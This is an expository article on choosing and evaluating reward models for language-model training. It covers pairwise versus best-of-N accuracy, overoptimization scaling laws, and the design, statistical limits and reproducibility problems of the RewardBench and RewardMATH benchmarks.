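# Choosing reward models: best-of-N accuracy, pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench, and the limits of public leaderboards

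## What pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy measure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Language model developers use reward models when people can't check every answer by hand, for instance to pick the best of several answers or to provide the signal that trains a chatbot. Many reward models are free to download, but a team usually has to choose one before it knows how well any of them will work for its purpose.

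People choose reward models mainly by two measurements. Pairwise accuracy is the share of prepared answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. RewardBench, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks reward models this way. Best-of-N accuracy comes from a small trial of actual use. A language model writes N answers to each problem, the reward model picks one, and the accuracy is the share of picks that are correct. The two measurements can rank the same reward models in opposite order, and much of the reason is arithmetic.

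### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a method that is still standard. They took a language model already tuned to summarize Reddit posts and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Paid labellers read two summaries of the same post and marked the better one. The researchers then trained the model to score the marked summary (the "chosen" answer) above the other (the "rejected" answer).

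The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcome of paired contests, connects scores to choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer y1 beats answer y2 is then

P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / (exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write this loss for a single pair as

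loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the chosen answer's score leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs in the wrong order and very little for pairs that are already well separated.

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score means little on its own. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1 on another. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

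Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On one batch of summaries, two labellers agreed on 68.6% of comparisons, while the larger reward model agreed with a labeller on 70.8%. A reward model with 70% pairwise accuracy on human preferences may therefore be about as good as the labels allow. Math problems with checkable answers mostly avoid this limit, which is probably one reason they are so common in tests of reward models.

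### Selecting, labelling and rewarding

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N answers from a language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing their values without changing their order does not affect which answer is kept.

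A second use is to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. The developer samples several answers from the policy, scores them, and labels a high-scoring one chosen and a low-scoring one rejected. The bottom of the ranking matters here as well as the top, because mislabelling a good answer as rejected trains the policy to avoid it.

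The third use is reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy towards answers that earned more, over and over. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score as the reward. They subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π0(y given x))

Here π is the policy being trained, π0 is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least trustworthy. PPO uses the sizes of the scores, and their spread across a policy's answers affects how fast training changes the policy. Neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-N accuracy measures the sizes or the spread.

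### The two metrics and their reference points

For a set of labelled pairs,

pairwise accuracy = (pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (all pairs)

and random scores earn 50%. When a problem has several correct and several wrong answers, a tester can compare every correct one with every wrong one. With half credit for ties, the result is a quantity that statisticians know as the area under the ROC curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. It matters whether the two answers belong to the same problem. A reward model that merely gave high scores on easy problems and low scores on hard ones would do well on a pooled version of this figure, and it would be useless for picking among answers to one problem.

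Best-of-N accuracy, which some papers write as rm@N, is

best-of-N accuracy = (problems where the top-scored of N answers is correct) / (all problems)

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the policy and on N as well as on the reward model. Two reward models can be compared only on answers from the same policy, preferably the same stored answers.

A single batch of N answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, because luck decides which answers turn up. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, describes a cheap remedy. The tester stores M answers per problem, with M at least as large as N, scores each answer once, and averages over every possible subset of N. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the M answers from highest score to lowest. The i-th answer is the top of a subset exactly when the other N − 1 members all come from the M − i answers below it,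 so in a random subset this happens with probability

C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (*WebGPT* sorts from the bottom up, so its formula looks slightly different.) Adding these probabilities over the positions of the correct answers gives an unbiased estimate for the problem, and the average over problems gives best-of-N accuracy. The same M answers serve for every N up to M. At N = M only one subset exists, and the averaging no longer helps.

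A best-of-N figure is hard to interpret without the single-sample average and pass@N. The single-sample average is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, which is also the best-of-N accuracy to expect from random scores. Pass@N is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the N. It is the upper limit on best-of-N accuracy, because a reward model can only choose among those N answers. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@N for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, when p is 0.2, pass@8 is 83%.

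Majority vote, or maj@N, picks the most common final answer among the N samples and needs no reward model. It works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of the samples reach the correct number and the rest are spread over many wrong numbers, the vote usually succeeds. If 30% are correct but 40% make the same mistake, the vote usually fails for large N, even though pass@N is close to 100%. A reward model that cannot beat the vote on math problems is hard to justify for this purpose, since the vote needs only the samples.

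### Eight answers, two rankings

Take one problem with eight stored answers, four correct (C) and four wrong (W), and two reward models that sort them differently, highest score first:

- Model A: W C C C C W W W
- Model B: C W W W W C C C

The four correct and four wrong answers form 16 correct-wrong pairs. Model A scores each correct answer above three of the four wrong ones, so it ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, or 75%. Model B scores one correct answer above all four wrong ones and the other three correct answers below all of them, so it ranks only 4 pairs correctly, or 25%. But best-of-8 selects only the highest-scoring answer, so it returns a correct answer with model B and a wrong one with model A.

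The estimator shows what happens in between.

| N | Model A | Model B | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 79% |
| 3 | 61% | 39% | 93% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At N = 2, model A is far ahead, as its pairwise accuracy would suggest. The two models are level at N = 4, and model B leads by a growing margin at larger N. A real reward model would probably not rank answers like model B across a whole test set. On single problems, though, reward models often make a confident mistake at the top of an otherwise sensible ranking, and pairwise accuracy barely penalizes that mistake.

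Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the general relation. Fix one problem, let p be the policy's chance of a correct answer, and let A be the pairwise accuracy over the policy's own answers to it. Best-of-2 succeeds whenever both answers are correct, and with probability A when one is correct and one is wrong:

best-of-2 accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

Pairwise accuracy on a policy's own samples thus fixes best-of-2 accuracy completely. For large N it fixes very little. What counts then is the ratio at the very top of the score range: how many times likelier a correct answer is to land there than a wrong one. Call the ratio S. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy on the problem approaches

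S·p / (S·p + 1 − p)

unless some correct answers outscore every possible wrong one, in which case it approaches 100%. With S = 9 and p = 0.5 the limit is 90%. With the same reward model quality and a harder problem, p = 0.1, the limit is only 50%, even as pass@N climbs towards 100%.

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers has the same kind of ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random accepted answer. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. With 16 samples, pass@16 is 97%, but the system succeeds about 80% of the time, and more samples can't raise that above 82%. With N samples, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the false-acceptance rate, so the loss can be too small to notice when N is small.

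Best-of-N accuracy at small N is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues proved that results up to any given N are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%, unless the tester knows more about the scores. Their experiments found less extreme differences. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, several reward models performed almost identically up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, scores from a small and a large Qwen3 model gave the same accuracy with few samples but different accuracies with more.

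### What 90% pairwise accuracy implies

Suppose a reward model gets 90% of pairs right, and a correct answer has to beat nine wrong ones. If the nine comparisons were independent, the correct answer would win all of them with probability 0.9^9, or about 39%. This figure helps correct the impression that 90% is nearly perfect, but the comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same correct answer. If that answer scores very high, it wins all nine, and if it scores low, it probably loses several.

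This dependence can raise the correct answer's chance of beating all nine wrong answers but cannot lower it. If the wrong answers are independent random draws, then for any given score of the correct answer, that chance is the ninth power of the share of wrong answers that score lower. The average of ninth powers is never smaller than the ninth power of the average, so the overall chance is at least 39%. It is at most 90%, because beating all nine can be no likelier than beating one. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the chance is about 61%. A pairwise accuracy of 90% is thus consistent with best-of-10 success rates from 39% to 90%, and a tester has to run best-of-10 to find the actual rate.

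Wrong answers can also share a flaw that raises their reward model scores. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question was pointless. Their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, while the larger model usually scored the original higher. Few ordinary test pairs contain such a flaw, so it barely lowers pairwise accuracy. But the more answers a policy writes, the more likely it is that at least one has the flaw.

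### Overoptimization

Model A's column in the table rises from 50% to 64% and then falls to zero. This is an example of overoptimization, in which pushing the reward model's score higher past some point lowers true quality. Dorner and colleagues showed that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy can decline with larger N only if some higher-scored band of answers is correct less often than a lower-scored band. The W at the top of model A's ranking is such a band.

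Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. When they optimized against the proxies, with either best-of-N or PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. The experiments also gave weak evidence in favor of pairwise tests, since proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs seemed to hold up equally well under optimization. However, those held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, which is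 rarely true of a public benchmark.

To put a number on optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers from the optimized policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N the usual formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. It follows from treating each answer's rank as a number u between 0 and 1. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1) where a single answer has density 1, and the average logarithm of that ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N. The value is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), with α and β depending on the proxy. They had fitted this curve on data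 up to N = 1,000, and it then held in a test up to N = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence formula is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large N is, but the formula grows without limit. For long written solutions, where the model almost never produces the same text twice, the formula is close to exact.

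KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-N with PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence to reach the same gold score, and that the two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy's score. Even so, a best-of-8 test applies only mild optimization pressure, and a reward model that passes it may fail later in a long PPO run. Overoptimization can also occur in DPO, which trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO version of the curve, d(α − β log d), fits DPO-style training well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

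More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, found that performance grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of the divergence and the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Once the amount of data limits performance, a team would have to multiply its data, not just add to it, to gain from further optimization.

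### How large a difference is real

An accuracy p measured on n independent problems has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 76.5% to 83.5%. On 60 problems with accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American math contest often used as a test, have only 60 problems combined. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* judged that too few for reliable evaluation and used the contests from 1983 to 2024 instead. The n in the formula is the number of problems, not pairs, because ten pairs built from one prompt carry much less information than ten pairs from ten prompts.

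Two reward models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same stored answers, because only the problems that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that on 500 problems, the first model alone is right on 30 and the second alone on 20. The first leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 500 problems, each with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

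## RewardBench, the first public leaderboard

Before 2024, developers had few ways to compare their reward models with other people's. They usually measured how often a model agreed with labels from older projects, such as the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues. Disagreement between labellers capped accuracy on those sets at roughly 60 to 70%, and several newer preference datasets had no test set. In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released RewardBench, a test set with code to run it and a public leaderboard.

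Each item in RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Wherever possible, the chosen answer is better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one. A good reward model should therefore get every pair right, which nobody could expect on the older sets.

### The pairs

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections, and most of its prompts come from existing tests of language models. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench test chatbots on open-ended requests. LLMBar contains trick questions for AI judges. XSTest and Do-Not-Answer test whether a chatbot refuses the right requests. HumanEvalPack is a set of programming problems, and PRM800K is an OpenAI collection of math solutions with human labels on individual steps.

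| Section | Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
| | MT-Bench Easy | 28 | rated 10 | rated 1 |
| | MT-Bench Medium | 40 | rated 9 | rated 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard (456) | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | rated 7 or 8 | rated 5 or 6 |
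| | LLMBar Natural | 100 | better of two ordinary answers | the other answer |
| | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | follows the prompt | answers a related prompt |
| | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | follows the prompt | answers a similar prompt by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | follows the prompt | deliberately unhelpful, by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar Manual | 46 | follows the prompt | hand-made trick answer |
| Safety (740) | Refusals, Dangerous | 100 | refusal | dangerous text |
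| | Refusals, Offensive | 100 | refusal | offensive text |
| | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | refusal | compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | compliance | refusal |
| | Do-Not-Answer | 136 | harmless answer | harmful answer |
| Reasoning (1,431) | PRM Math | 447 | human-written solution | wrong solution by a GPT-4 variant |
| | HumanEvalPack, six languages | 6 × 164 | working code | code with a bug |

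The MT-Bench ratings came from GPT-4. Members of the team then read the candidate pairs and threw out those with wrong or contradictory labels, including about 10% of the MT-Bench answers. They were told not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the test artificially easy. In MT-Bench Hard, most of the differences were stylistic, and the team accepted a label if there was some reason for it, so a reward model's miss on one of those 37 pairs may only reflect a different style preference.

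The team also tried to keep reward models from scoring well by preferring longer answers, so it aimed for chosen answers that were about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. In AlpacaEval Length, for example, the two source models' answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

### One score from 23 subsets

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning is the average of the math score and the code score, although code has more than twice as many pairs. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on four older test sets with about 17,000 pairs in total, and it gets half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks vaguely defined. The final score is

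score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

Under this formula, one Chat pair moves the final score about 5.5 times as much as one code pair. Developers have no obvious reason to want this balance, and a team building a coding assistant should look at the subset scores instead.

Missing results also affected the rankings. Some models on the mid-2024 leaderboard had no Prior Sets result, and their published scores match a plain average of the other four sections. This helped them, because most models did poorly on Prior Sets. The judge model Prometheus 8x7B v2.0 ranked above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO by 75.3 to 74.8, but Nous-Hermes was ahead by 77.2 to 75.3 on the four sections that both completed. Later papers often leave out Prior Sets altogether, so RewardBench scores from different papers may be calculated with different formulas.

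Developers submit models through GitHub, and the evaluation code handles several kinds. An ordinary reward model scores the two answers separately, while a language model acting as a judge reads both and names the better one. A model trained with DPO has no scoring layer, but the code can derive a score from its probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π0(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

As before, π is the trained model and π0 the model it started from. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the code compares two answers. The code still needs π0, but some developers never say which model they used. When Lambert and colleagues left π0 out of the calculation for 14 DPO models, the average scores fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but wrong π0 reduced accuracy to about chance.

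### Early findings and the open question

Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement covered more than 30 models, with Starling-RM-34B in first place. By mid-2024 the leaderboard had more than 80 models, and a much smaller one, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, led with a score of 89.0. Lambert and colleagues described their work as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, and it revealed differences that developers could not easily have seen before. Scores on Reasoning ranged from about 33% to 97%. Many models with good overall scores were close to chance on Chat Hard, where the rejected response is often well written but answers the wrong question.

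The Safety results were probably the most useful for a developer. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal in only 18% of the dangerous pairs, but it preferred the helpful answer in 95% of the XSTest pairs where the request merely sounded unsafe. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal in 93% of the dangerous pairs and the helpful answer in 42% of the harmless ones. Training a policy on UltraRM-13b's scores could make it too compliant, while training it on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's could make it refuse too much, a difference that a single average would hide.

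The RewardBench team left open whether higher scores lead to better policies. They called a study of the link "a crucial next step" and reported that experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO were under way. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) later found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the results of training with those models.

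### How much 2,985 pairs can resolve

Lambert and colleagues published no error bars, reasoning that repeated runs of the same model would vary little. However, rerunning a model on the same prompts cannot show how much its score depends on which prompts are in the test. The standard error formula from the previous section estimates this, and at 90% accuracy it gives the following figures.

| Set | Pairs | Effect of one pair on the set's score | Standard error at 90% |
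|---|---|---|---|
| All four sections | 2,985 | 0.03 points | 0.5 points |
| Safety | 740 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| PRM Math | 447 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| Chat | 358 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| One programming language | 164 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

The first row weights all pairs equally, but the leaderboard does not. For ArmoRM, combining the errors of the four sections with equal weights gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. Around two-thirds of the variance comes from Chat Hard, which has few pairs and ArmoRM's lowest accuracy, 76.8%. The six code subsets also provide less information than their size suggests, because they repeat the same 164 problems in different programming languages. If a model that fails a problem in Python tends to fail it in Java too, the standard error for code at 96% accuracy could be as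 high as 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 for 984 unrelated problems.

Because every model is scored on the same pairs, a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than these figures imply. Suppose two models both score 90% and share half their mistakes. Each then has about 149 mistakes that the other avoids, and the standard error of the difference is sqrt(298)/2,985, or 0.6 points. One model would have to lead by about 1.1 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If both score 95%, the threshold falls to about 0.8 points. The section weights probably raise both thresholds a little.

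By this standard, ArmoRM's 3.3-point lead over the next open model in mid-2024 was real, but the 0.2-point gap between Eurus-RM-7b (81.6) and Starling-RM-34B (81.4) was too small to be meaningful. When several top models score above 90% and within a point of each other, their order is mostly noise. With more than a hundred entries, luck with the prompts is also likely to have raised the top model's score a little.

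A large percentage gap on a small subset can come from only a few answers. Starling-RM-34B beat ArmoRM by 76.6% to 66.0% on LLMBar GPTOut, a difference of five answers.

Some sections also contribute little to the ranking because nearly every model does well on them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 language models into reward models with the same training data, and most scored 90 to 95% on Chat. One with only half a billion parameters scored 89.9% on Chat and 45.6% on Chat Hard. The high Chat scores are not very surprising given how the easy pairs were built. In AlpacaEval Easy, the chosen answers come from a model with a 98% win rate on AlpacaEval and the rejected ones from a model with a 26% win rate.

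### Reused prompts and artificial mistakes

Reusing prompts from public tests saved a lot of work, partly because other researchers had already checked many of the answers. It also made contamination more likely, as Lambert and colleagues acknowledged for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

The rejected answers are a more basic problem. Frick and colleagues objected that benchmark builders often make them by altering a good answer or changing the prompt, so the mistakes don't look like those a policy makes by itself. Several RewardBench subsets fit this description. In many code pairs, the working and buggy programs differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The rejected GPTOut answers came from asking GPT-4 to be unhelpful. For some XSTest prompts, no model had refused, so the team inserted a stock one-sentence refusal.

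In many RewardBench pairs, the two answers come from different models, and a reward model can sometimes pick the right one by recognizing the source. That cue doesn't help in best-of-N sampling, where all the answers come from one policy and have much the same style. The Dangerous and Offensive subsets pair refusals from GPT-3.5 with text from a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. These pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals, but not whether it can tell a good refusal from a clumsy one, which is what matters after a policy has learned to refuse.

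The math subset has the same weakness in a stronger form, because people wrote all the chosen solutions and a language model wrote all the rejected ones. A reward model with no math ability should score about 50% here. But beaver-7b-v1.0-reward scored 8.7%, so it must have been rewarding some feature of the machine-written solutions. OpenAssistant's oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b scored 95.1%, but it has just 1.4 billion parameters and scored only about 60% on code, so it is hard to believe that its math score came from checking the algebra. Human solutions tend to be shorter because they skip steps, and this easy cue can raise or lower a reward model's score.

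### Are the labels right?

Critics of the math subset sometimes cite a claim that 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. The claim appears on the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), which attributes it to "recent findings" without naming a study. Readers can't tell who checked which annotations or what counted as an error, so the number deserves little weight by itself.

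Even if the 20% figure for PRM800K is accurate, it does not mean that 20% of RewardBench's math labels are wrong. PRM800K labels single steps, whereas RewardBench labels one whole solution as better than another. The chosen solution is a reference answer from MATH, a set of competition problems, so a mistaken step label in PRM800K does not make it wrong. Lambert and colleagues kept only problems on which the language model had made an error. If they identified errors by the final answer, the step labels had no effect, but if they relied on the step labels, some of the rejected answers may be correct machine solutions.

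If, in the worst case, 20% of the 447 pairs contain two correct solutions, a judge going by correctness alone would have to guess on those 89 pairs and could expect to score at most about 90%. ArmoRM scored 98.7%, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports over 90% for a simple judge based on GPT-4o. These results make a 20% rate look unlikely but don't rule it out, because a model could also win such pairs by favoring the human style. Either way, the effect on the ranking would be small, since math makes up a ninth of the final score and a loss of 10 points there lowers the total by about 1.1.

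The best direct evidence on label quality comes from Ahrabian and colleagues. They sampled 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and had three senior doctoral students in language processing judge each one. The students' majority vote agreed with RewardBench's label on 49 of the 50 pairs.

Wrong labels should be most common among the pairs that good models keep missing, so 98% agreement on these pairs is stronger evidence of label quality than 98% on a random sample would be. But with only 50 pairs, one disagreement is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% among such hard pairs, and Ahrabian and colleagues did not report how many of the 50 were math problems. The check also doesn't address the problem of artificial rejected answers, because a correctly labeled pair can still poorly represent the choices that a reward model will face in use.

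### The same model, different scores

The software can also introduce errors. A user found that one reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, agreed with the labels in the UltraFeedback preference dataset 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% of the time, depending on whether the RewardBench tool processed one, two or three examples at once. This setting, the batch size, should affect only speed. Lambert investigated and published the results in his newsletter, Interconnects, as *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*.

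He found several causes, most of them outside RewardBench's code. A widely used software library mishandled batches for DeBERTa, an older type of language model, without warning. Five identical copies of one text received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. When the software shortened long texts, it could cut off the end marker at which a reward model produces its score. Many developers had published reward models with the wrong number of outputs, and some users applied the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic also added some variation.

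After changes to the tool, a strong and correctly built reward model still scored 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6% on 985 UltraFeedback pairs at batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. Lambert's two main examples don't support his suspicion that models with a wide gap between chosen and rejected scores would be more stable. The strong model had an average gap of 2.6 and its accuracy varied by 1.1 points, while an older OpenAssistant model with a gap of 0.8 varied by 1.0. He concluded that an error of 1 to 3% on most results was unavoidable.

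UltraFeedback is the source of that estimate, which may not carry over exactly to RewardBench's pairs. But if it is even roughly right, differences in software can affect scores more than chance variation in the prompts. A developer comparing two reward models should run both on the same machine with the same settings, rather than compare a score they computed themselves with one from the leaderboard.

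Odd subset scores are worth investigating because the overall average can hide them. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model picked the working program in all 164 Python pairs but in only one of the 164 C++ pairs. A real ability to judge code would not produce this pattern, so a software fault or a formatting quirk is a likelier explanation.

### Saturation

RewardBench drew more than 150 entries, according to Ahrabian and colleagues. In December 2024, half of the top 30 were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. Many of the models being compared were therefore closely related, even though the same study found that other base models of similar size could do better.

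Meanwhile, RewardBench was running out of hard pairs. The GPT-4o judge in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* scored above 97% on every code subset, leaving at most five pairs per language, and fewer than 45 in math, to improve on. In RewardBench's own 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored only 72.5% on the math pairs. The later judge may have used a newer version of the model, but a different prompt could also explain much of the gain.

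As of September 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results lists RewardBench as saturated. In 2025, Malik and colleagues at Ai2 released a successor, RewardBench 2, which uses new human-written prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

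## RewardMATH and a comparison of sixteen test designs

Researchers at Yonsei University in South Korea studied how much it matters that RewardBench's math pairs compare human solutions with machine-written ones. In October 2024 they published RewardMATH, which has more wrong answers per problem and a correct answer that looks more like the wrong ones. In 2025 they measured which of sixteen ways of building such a test best predicted a reward model's usefulness.

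### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, RewardMATH has 483 problems. All of them come from MATH500, a standard sample of 500 problems from the MATH competition set. Each has one correct solution, which GPT-4 produced by rewriting the human solution, and nine wrong ones. The wrong solutions come from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025).

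Kim and colleagues report two figures for each reward model. The first is accuracy, the share of problems on which the correct solution outscores all nine wrong ones. A tie counts as a failure, and random scoring gives an accuracy of 10%. Because accuracy is strict, they add the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank for the correct solution. A correct solution counts as 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if last, and random scoring averages about 0.29.

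Suppose two reward models each rank the correct solution first out of ten on 20% of problems. On the other 80%, one model always ranks it second and the other always ranks it last. Both are 20% accurate, but their mean reciprocal ranks are 0.60 and 0.28. Best-of-10 sampling would work equally well with either, but the difference could matter for DPO data or PPO.

Scores on RewardMATH were far lower than on RewardBench's math pairs. ArmoRM fell from 98.7% to 20.5%. Internlm2-7b-reward did best among the ordinary reward models, with 37.3%, and *AceMath* (2024) reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower. Part of the drop comes from having to rank the correct solution above nine wrong ones instead of one. Internlm2-7b-reward beats one randomly chosen wrong solution 75.1% of the time. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would win all of them on only 7.6% of problems, so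 37.3% is much better than it looks.

Most language models acting as judges scored close to zero, except for the GPT-4 family. Many gave all ten solutions the same mark, and a tie counts as a failure, so the low scores are partly due to the marking scale. Du and colleagues had the same problem with a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave whole-number marks, tended to be generous and scored 13.3%.

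Du and colleagues did much better with the same model by feeding it each solution and measuring the average probability it assigned to the final answer, instead of asking it for a judgment. The method scored 27.1% with no extra training, more than most of the trained reward models in their comparison, and a 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.2%. Across eight language models, the score correlated at 0.83 with how well the models solved MATH problems themselves. RewardMATH scores therefore seem to depend heavily on whether a model can work out the answer. That is a sensible thing for a math test to measure, but a model with MATH answers in its training data could have an advantage.

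### How one reward model fell from 95% to 7%

The small OpenAssistant model oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b ("Oasst" from here on) scored 7.0% on RewardMATH, compared with a hard-to-believe 95.1% on RewardBench's math pairs. Kim and colleagues emphasize that its RewardMATH score is lower than that of beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which they call the lowest-ranked model in RewardBench.

The rankings in this comparison apply only to math. Oasst scored 69.5 overall on RewardBench in mid-2024. Lambert and colleagues listed it among the leading small models, but its score was too low for the top 20 open models. Beaver scored 60.4% on the math pairs, the lowest of the nine ordinary reward models that the Yonsei group tested. Its lead over Oasst on RewardMATH, 7.25% to 7.04%, amounts to one problem out of 483. More importantly, both models did slightly worse than random scores would.

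Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, showed where Oasst's 95.1% came from by changing the pairs one part at a time. They kept RewardBench's wrong solutions, which an "unaligned" GPT-4 (a version without training on human feedback) had written, and had GPT-4o rewrite each human solution step by step in its own words. The correct solutions still reached the same answers, but Oasst's score dropped to 20.2%. When the wrong solution came from a randomly chosen model instead, Oasst scored 50.6%, about chance.

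Length is the most obvious cue. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. One problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution factors 240 and gives the correct answer, 900, in two lines. The unaligned GPT-4 solution takes eight numbered steps and gives the wrong answer, 225. A reward model that prefers short solutions would get this pair right without checking the math.

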